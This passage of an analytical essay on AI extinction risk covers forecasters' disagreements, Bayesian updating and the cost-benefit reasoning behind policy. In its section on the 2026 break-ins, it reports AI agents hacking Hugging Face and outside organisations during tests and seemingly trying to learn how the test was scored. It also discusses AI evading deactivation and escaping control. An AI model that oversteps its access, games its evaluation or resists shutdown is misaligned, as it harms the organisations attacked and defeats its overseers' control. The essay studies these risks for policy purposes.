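Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. After such a finding, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. That seems right, but the median estimate would still rise only to 1 per cent, and the sceptics saw only a 1 per cent chance of such a finding by 2030.

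People concerned about AI extinction disagreed about what it would mean if testers found a dangerous AI. Some would be more worried because dangerous AI had arrived sooner, and others would be less worried because the testers had caught it in time.

### Which events would move whom

The table gives the median answers to some of the other questions. Before considering the questions, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.1 per cent and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent.

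| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| An AI intentionally sways a democratic election on its own | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
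| A panel chosen by the concerned judges that alignment has a solution in principle | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

Faster economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of transformative AI, wouldn't change either side's median estimate of the risk. Solving alignment would almost end the concerned side's worry but wouldn't affect the median sceptic, who never thought humanity's survival depended on it.

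Each side's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. One sceptic, asked about the alignment researchers, said they "seem to think very differently to me". Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change as a sign of new evidence and weren't planning just to follow the crowd. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what would change the minds of the superforecasters and the alignment researchers.

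People also don't know very well how they would react, so their statements about what would change their minds are worth recording but aren't reliable forecasts. In the first row of the table, the concerned said they would be less worried if AI had killed large numbers of people, perhaps because they expected governments to respond. After about an hour's thought, their median estimate fell to 17 per cent, but when they had spent only ten minutes on a similar question, it rose to 37 per cent. One of them thought that such killings would mean a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, and another thought 6 per cent. The concerned also mostly said that new government policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started paying attention.

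### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the world's population, or a collapse in how people rate their own lives.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
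| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' periods add up to more than their total because each figure is a separate median.)

Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. Both groups gave AI about a 90 per cent chance of outperforming people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems. One sceptic said his view of the danger would be substantially different for the twenty-second century or later.

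The two sides still disagree about extinction this century. The concerned group gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would deliberately cause it by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02 per cent. The long-range figures also deserve little weight, because most of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from questions that were resolved within two years. But a group that sees a 30 per cent chance of disaster doesn't think the danger is a fantasy, even if it expects any disaster to be centuries away.

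Some of the remaining gap depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wrote that the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected. In most of his scenarios AI takes permanent control, but the economy keeps growing and many people survive. If that happened, he would say the concerned had been right, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe under the study's definition.

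### Nothing seen by November 2025

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the evidence already favours the sceptics. He says the extinction argument depends on three things: AI that keeps improving itself, AI with its own strategic awareness, and misalignment that is lethal and impossible to fix. On 30 November 2025 he wrote that nobody had observed any of them in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good first described an intelligence explosion. In his view this absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism".

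He is right about the direction, since an argument that predicts something should lose support when the predicted thing doesn't appear. How much support it should lose depends on how likely that thing was to have appeared by then if the argument was correct. For most of the past sixty years no computer could hold a conversation, and even a firm believer in Good's idea wouldn't have expected an intelligence explosion in 1985. Suppose someone put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. She thought that if a catastrophe was coming, there was a one in ten chance that one of El Louadi's three signs would have appeared by late 2025, and that if it wasn't coming, none would have. The absence of all three should lower her estimate to about 9 per cent.

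El Louadi also makes his opponents sound more definite than they were. He writes that both *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* say superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity, or make it obsolete, within a decade. But *AI 2027* has one ending without the biological attack, and Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if someone builds superintelligence without predicting when that will happen.

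His best evidence concerns AI self-improvement. He reports that human researchers came up with every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and that in self-improvement experiments, modest gains levelled off after a round or two. This is what we would expect if AI progress still depended on people, and it was a fair point against anyone who thought an intelligence explosion had begun.

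His two charts are weaker evidence. The first shows a smooth line from 2012 to 2025, which he takes as proof that AI hasn't started to accelerate itself. But he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, assuming its usual relationship with performance, instead of using measured performance. The line would therefore have been smooth even if AI had begun to improve itself. The second chart shows that yearly gains on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks.

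El Louadi's third sign differs from the others because lethal misalignment can't appear until it has killed people. Anyone who waited for it before worrying would be too late to prevent those deaths.

### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eight months after El Louadi's paper. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

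These events make El Louadi's first two claims harder to defend. The agents devised and carried out a plan nobody had asked for, which is at least a primitive version of the strategic behaviour he said was missing. On self-improvement, the July letter from AI workers reported that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, though they had not demonstrated this in the letter. The events provide little evidence about his third claim, because the agents attacked computers and not people.

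In 2023 the sceptics said that real demonstrations would shift their views, and the break-ins were real. But the METR question required a conclusion that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Breaking into a company takes some of the same skills but doesn't show that models can do all three. It is especially weak evidence that they can evade deactivation if Mitchell is right that watchful engineers could have shut the agents down.

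Rosenberg and colleagues had warned that the two sides might interpret the same question differently. A concerned person who is asked whether an AI will resist being shut down may imagine one that defies governments, while a sceptic may imagine one that only technically meets the definition. One sceptic in the project said in advance that models might have the three abilities only in a very weak form, and that finding them would probably lead people to work harder on safety.

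Reactions in 2026 followed this pattern. Singal saw the break-ins as the behaviour that people worried about AI had predicted, while Ball saw them as the result of careless engineering. Both readings fit what Singal and Ball already believed, so it helps to ask how likely someone holding each view would have thought the break-ins were before they happened.

How much the attack should change a sceptic's mind depends on why she was sceptical. One who thought of AI as a tool that does only what its users ask should have been surprised, and should now be more concerned. One who trusted people to notice problems and fix them had less reason to be surprised by the attack, but should be troubled that nobody was watching. One who had always expected badly supervised software to cause trouble has little reason to change her estimate. People who were already concerned shouldn't change their estimates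 much either if they expected something like this, because those estimates already allowed for it.

Even if both sides agreed on how strong the evidence was, they would still be far apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent and a concerned person puts it at 20 per cent, and both decide that the break-ins were four times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. The sceptic should then raise their estimate to about 0.5 per cent and the concerned person to 50 per cent. The gap between them would grow from 20 percentage points to nearly 50, although both had reasoned correctly from the same facts.

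Some sceptics do change their views, as Marcus did after xAI's trouble with Grok, though he still wrote of absurd fantasies after the break-ins a year later. Grace's latest survey can't show how researchers in general reacted to the break-ins, because they answered it in December 2024, a year and a half earlier. The most informative follow-up would be to ask the same 22 people the same questions again and compare their new estimates with what they had said they would do.

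### What would count against the concerned

The concerned expect trouble, so they should become less confident if it doesn't come. Yael said she would lower her estimate from 22.9 to 19.4 per cent if METR or a similar group found no sign of the three abilities by the end of 2030. If five independent tests, each as informative as that one, all found nothing, her estimate should fall to about 9 per cent. Real tests overlap, so the true drop would be smaller, but a long run of clean results should still bring her much closer to the sceptics.

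Success with alignment would be stronger evidence. The second step of the extinction argument would be much weaker if engineers could reliably give each new generation of models the goals they intended, and the models kept to those goals in situations they couldn't recognise as tests. This should weaken Yudkowsky's case most, because it requires near-certainty that training produces the wrong goals.

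Years of living safely with very powerful AI would also count as evidence. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent and thinks that, if one is coming, there is an even chance it will happen within ten years of AI outperforming people at nearly everything. After ten years without a catastrophe, her estimate should fall to about 14 per cent. If she thinks there is again an even chance that any catastrophe still to come would happen in the next ten years, a second safe decade should lower her estimate to about 8 per cent.

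People who fear extinction can discount all of this evidence by saying that the systems so far weren't capable enough to be dangerous. They can give the same reply every time a new model turns out to be safe, based on Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the first critical try. The reply may be correct, but their prediction is testable only if they say in advance how capable a system must be before its good behaviour counts against them. Sceptics should likewise say now how serious an incident would have to be before they stopped blaming careless engineers.

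## Acting on a risk whose size is disputed

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before the concerned and the sceptics agree on how dangerous it is. When the two sides finished their eight weeks of argument in 2023, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 20 per cent. The second estimate is nearly 170 times the first, but some decisions are the same under both.

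### What a fifth of the risk is worth

Suppose a measure would remove a fifth of the risk, and the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. If the risk is 0.12 per cent, the expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people) is 9.6 million, and the measure would prevent a fifth of them, or about 1.9 million. If the risk is 20 per cent, it would prevent 320 million. These figures are averages over possible outcomes. The catastrophe probably wouldn't happen even without the measure, so the measure would probably save nobody, but it might save everybody.

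The table extends the example to smaller risks. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, but the last column uses $1 million, because most people live in poorer countries.

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Worth paying, at $1 million a life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 320 million | $320 trillion |
| 0.12% | 1.9 million | $1.9 trillion |
| 0.01% (LeCun's upper limit) | 160,000 | $160 billion |
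| One in a million | 1,600 | $1.6 billion |
| One in a billion | 1.6 | $1.6 million |

The median sceptic, the median concerned participant and someone at LeCun's upper limit should all want the measure if it is a research programme that costs $50 billion. Only the concerned participant should want it if it costs the world $10 trillion. These conclusions assume that the measure would remove a fifth of the risk, which is as much a guess as the probabilities are. If the $50 billion programme removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would save an expected 1.6 million lives at a probability of 20 per cent, which is enough to justify the cost, but only 9,600 at 0.12 per cent, which is too few.

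In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones makes a similar calculation for the United States. He points out that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year for two decades if the spending worked. In most of the scenarios he considers, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

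Scaled down to a fifth of the sceptics' 0.12 per cent, his rule still justifies spending about 0.12 per cent of GDP a year, or roughly $35 billion in the United States. Scaled up to a fifth of 20 per cent, it justifies spending 20 per cent of GDP a year. The rule probably fails before spending gets that high, since each further dollar people give up hurts more than the last.

### What waiting costs

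Some measures would cost lives as well as money. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years with it. Launching it now, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if:

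(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom's daily figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year. Suppose a one-year delay removes a fifth of the risk, and superintelligence would have prevented every death from the day it arrived. The delay would then lead to 62 million deaths. It would save 1.9 million expected lives if the risk is 0.12 per cent and 320 million if it is 20 per cent, so whether it saves lives on balance depends on which estimate is right. The break-even point is a risk of about 4 per cent.

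That point changes a lot if the other assumptions change. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, the delay would be worth it at any risk above 0.4 per cent. If a year's delay removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would be worth it only if the risk were above 78 per cent. People who argue about a pause should therefore spend as much time on what researchers would achieve during it as on p(doom). Bostrom favours moving quickly until a system is ready, then pausing briefly before releasing it widely, because researchers could learn most from testing the actual system.

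*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a much more cautious conclusion. Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity, and find that if the risk of extinction can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. This is mainly because they cap the satisfaction people can get from being richer. A 97 per cent risk breaks even if AI makes the future 35 times as valuable, as in Bostrom's simplest model, but the break-even risk falls to about 1 per cent if AI makes the future only 1 per cent more valuable. An earlier model by Jones, which *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises, fits this pattern. In that model, explosive growth justifies the danger only if extra wealth keeps its value unusually well, or if people also expect to live much longer.

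Bostrom's figure of 97 per cent comes from comparing life expectancies, which leaves out much that people care about. He notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that might double the years they have left. He also counts only people who are already alive. Someone who gives weight to future generations could accept a very long delay for a small reduction in risk, as Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he told critics that he wouldn't defend counting only living people as the correct approach, all things considered.

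His model implies that old and sick people should want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people do. But in *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about AI killing him before he is 65.

### Someone who can't tell which side is right

A minister who doesn't know whether to believe the sceptics or the concerned can still work out a figure to act on. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers had warned the night before that it was too cold to launch safely, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. A manager who thought there was even a one in ten chance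 that such engineers were right should have put the risk at about one in 1,000, a hundred times management's figure.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. If the minister thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that 0.12 per cent is the right figure and a 5 per cent chance that 20 per cent is, she should act as if the risk were about 1.1 per cent. To favour the one-year delay in the example, she would have to think the concerned group had about a 19 per cent chance of being right.

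Some sceptics would find even 1.1 per cent alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent, since both were "too damn high". Many of the sceptics thought even their own forecasts were worryingly high, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, so it would be unfair to cite them as saying that the danger is too small to bother with. But the right response can still depend on the probability, since a 1 per cent risk justifies the research programme but not the delay, while a 25 per cent risk justifies both.

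### Pascal's wager

A critic who dismisses the danger may mean that its probability is negligible, or that people should ignore it even though it isn't. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* says that philosophers who are confident there's nothing to worry about usually don't make clear which they mean. The best argument for ignoring a risk that isn't quite zero comes from Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God however small the chance that God exists, because the reward for belief would be infinite. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in people who treat extinction as almost infinitely bad because it would prevent every future life. On that view, extinction risk should always be everyone's top priority.

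Suppose ten million billion people could live in the future. A one in a trillion chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. By this reasoning, anyone could demand money to prevent an absurd disaster, and answer any doubts by making the disaster bigger. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that it is a reasonable worry about tiny probabilities, but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are very far from tiny.

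We can test his reply by counting only the 8 billion people alive now. If the risk is 20 or 0.12 per cent, the measure still saves millions of them, so the argument for it doesn't depend on a vast imagined population. That is also true at 0.01 per cent, though the measure saves fewer lives. At one in a billion, it saves fewer than two people, so anyone who wants to spend a large sum on it has to appeal to future generations, and the objection applies fully. At around one in a million, the objection applies only to expensive measures.

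This helps only if the probability is a real estimate. When the wording changed, the college graduates' median answer fell from 2 per cent to one in 30 million, which moved it from well outside the range where Pascal's wager is a problem to well inside it. Removing a fifth of the smaller risk would save only about 53 expected lives. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent is probably more stable, because they had studied the subject for weeks, but nobody has tested it with different wording.

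### Who owes whom a reason

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction, though not to companies or other private decision-makers doing so. Their concern is legitimacy. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from publishing models for anyone to download takes something valuable from the people who would have used them. It owes those people an explanation, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 10 per cent doesn't provide one.

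Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people who ask for restrictions must show that their risk estimates aren't inflated. Critics who think the risk is low don't have the same burden of proof, because they aren't trying to restrict anybody. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply average researchers' estimates.

But permitting a risk to other people also needs a justification. If a company builds a system that might kill everyone, it acts on the belief that the danger is acceptable. Reasonable people can reject that belief too, but they can't opt out of the consequences. A government that allows the project has also made a choice on their behalf, even if it passes no law.

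Price argues that who bears the burden of proof should depend on which mistake is worse. Criminal courts require the prosecution to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than freeing a guilty one. Emergency doctors investigate chest pain before anyone has proved that it is serious, because sending home one patient who is having a heart attack would be worse than examining many healthy people. Wrongly ignoring a risk of extinction would be the worst mistake of all, so Price puts the burden on people who want to disregard the danger, including the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering.

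Governments already use both rules. A company can sell a chair without anyone's permission, but it has to test a new drug before selling it, because a dangerous drug can kill many people before doctors notice. An AI system that could escape human control should be treated like a new drug, though people disagree about which systems could escape.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Price asks how much evidence justifies investigating a danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask how much justifies restricting people. If half the researchers who answer a survey see at least a one in ten chance of disaster, a government has a good reason to find out why. It would need better evidence, which outsiders could examine, before shutting down an industry.

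### Measures for every estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers replied that such policies should also do good if the risk is high. Some measures would do good in either case.

The clearest case is probably securing the places where companies test AI agents and monitoring the agents while they run. The break-ins of 2026 harmed real organisations, so better security would be worth having even if extinction were impossible. If a future system tries to escape, the same precautions may catch it. Similarly, manufacturers of made-to-order DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder to produce a plague, whether a person or an AI designed it.

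Research on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend also helps on both views. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) calls superintelligence remote and argues that most effort should go to more urgent harms, but it supports work on today's misaligned models, partly because that work might provide clues to the larger problem. If the risk is high, this research also has a drawback, because more obedient models are better products and companies may deploy them faster and with less supervision.

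Independent tests for dangerous abilities are also useful because their results could narrow the dispute. Bostrom models a decision-maker who tests a system repeatedly, releases it early if it keeps passing, and waits longer if it keeps failing. This strategy does better than any release date fixed in advance, as long as the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Governments could also agree now on what they would do after a particular finding. Suppose they promised a one-year halt if METR or a similar group concluded that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic in 2023 saw only a 1 per cent chance of this by 2030, so she would expect the losses from the promise to be a hundredth of those from an immediate halt. Concerned people would get the halt in the cases that worry them most. The promise would also partly meet the demand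 for legitimacy, because the restriction would be based on a published test result and not somebody's p(doom).

These measures are much less disruptive than a long pause, but if the risk really is 20 per cent, they may leave most of it in place. Someone who accepts that figure will reasonably want stronger measures, so the argument over probability matters again in deciding whether to go further.

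### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Even a cheap measure takes up attention that could have gone to fraud, biased software or deepfakes. Ball and others made this charge of distraction in 2026, and it has been tested directly.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each group read five news headlines with opening lines about AI destroying humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Across the experiments, all participants then judged whether AI could cause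 various harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

Headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

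One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which headlines about extinction lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested (*P* = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance, so the earlier drop was probably chance too.

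The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers stop caring about deepfakes. They are weak evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, because participants answered right after reading. Participants could also rate every risk as more worrying at once, whereas a minister with limited time or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation.

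*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support in the wider debate for the charge that discussing extinction distracts from immediate harms, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside that discussion. But interest in AI as a whole rose in those years, so attention to immediate harms could have grown and still be lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction. To find out, researchers would have to follow what legislators and funders do. They could check, for example, whether committees that hold hearings on extinction later hold fewer on fraud than similar committees that hold none on extinction.
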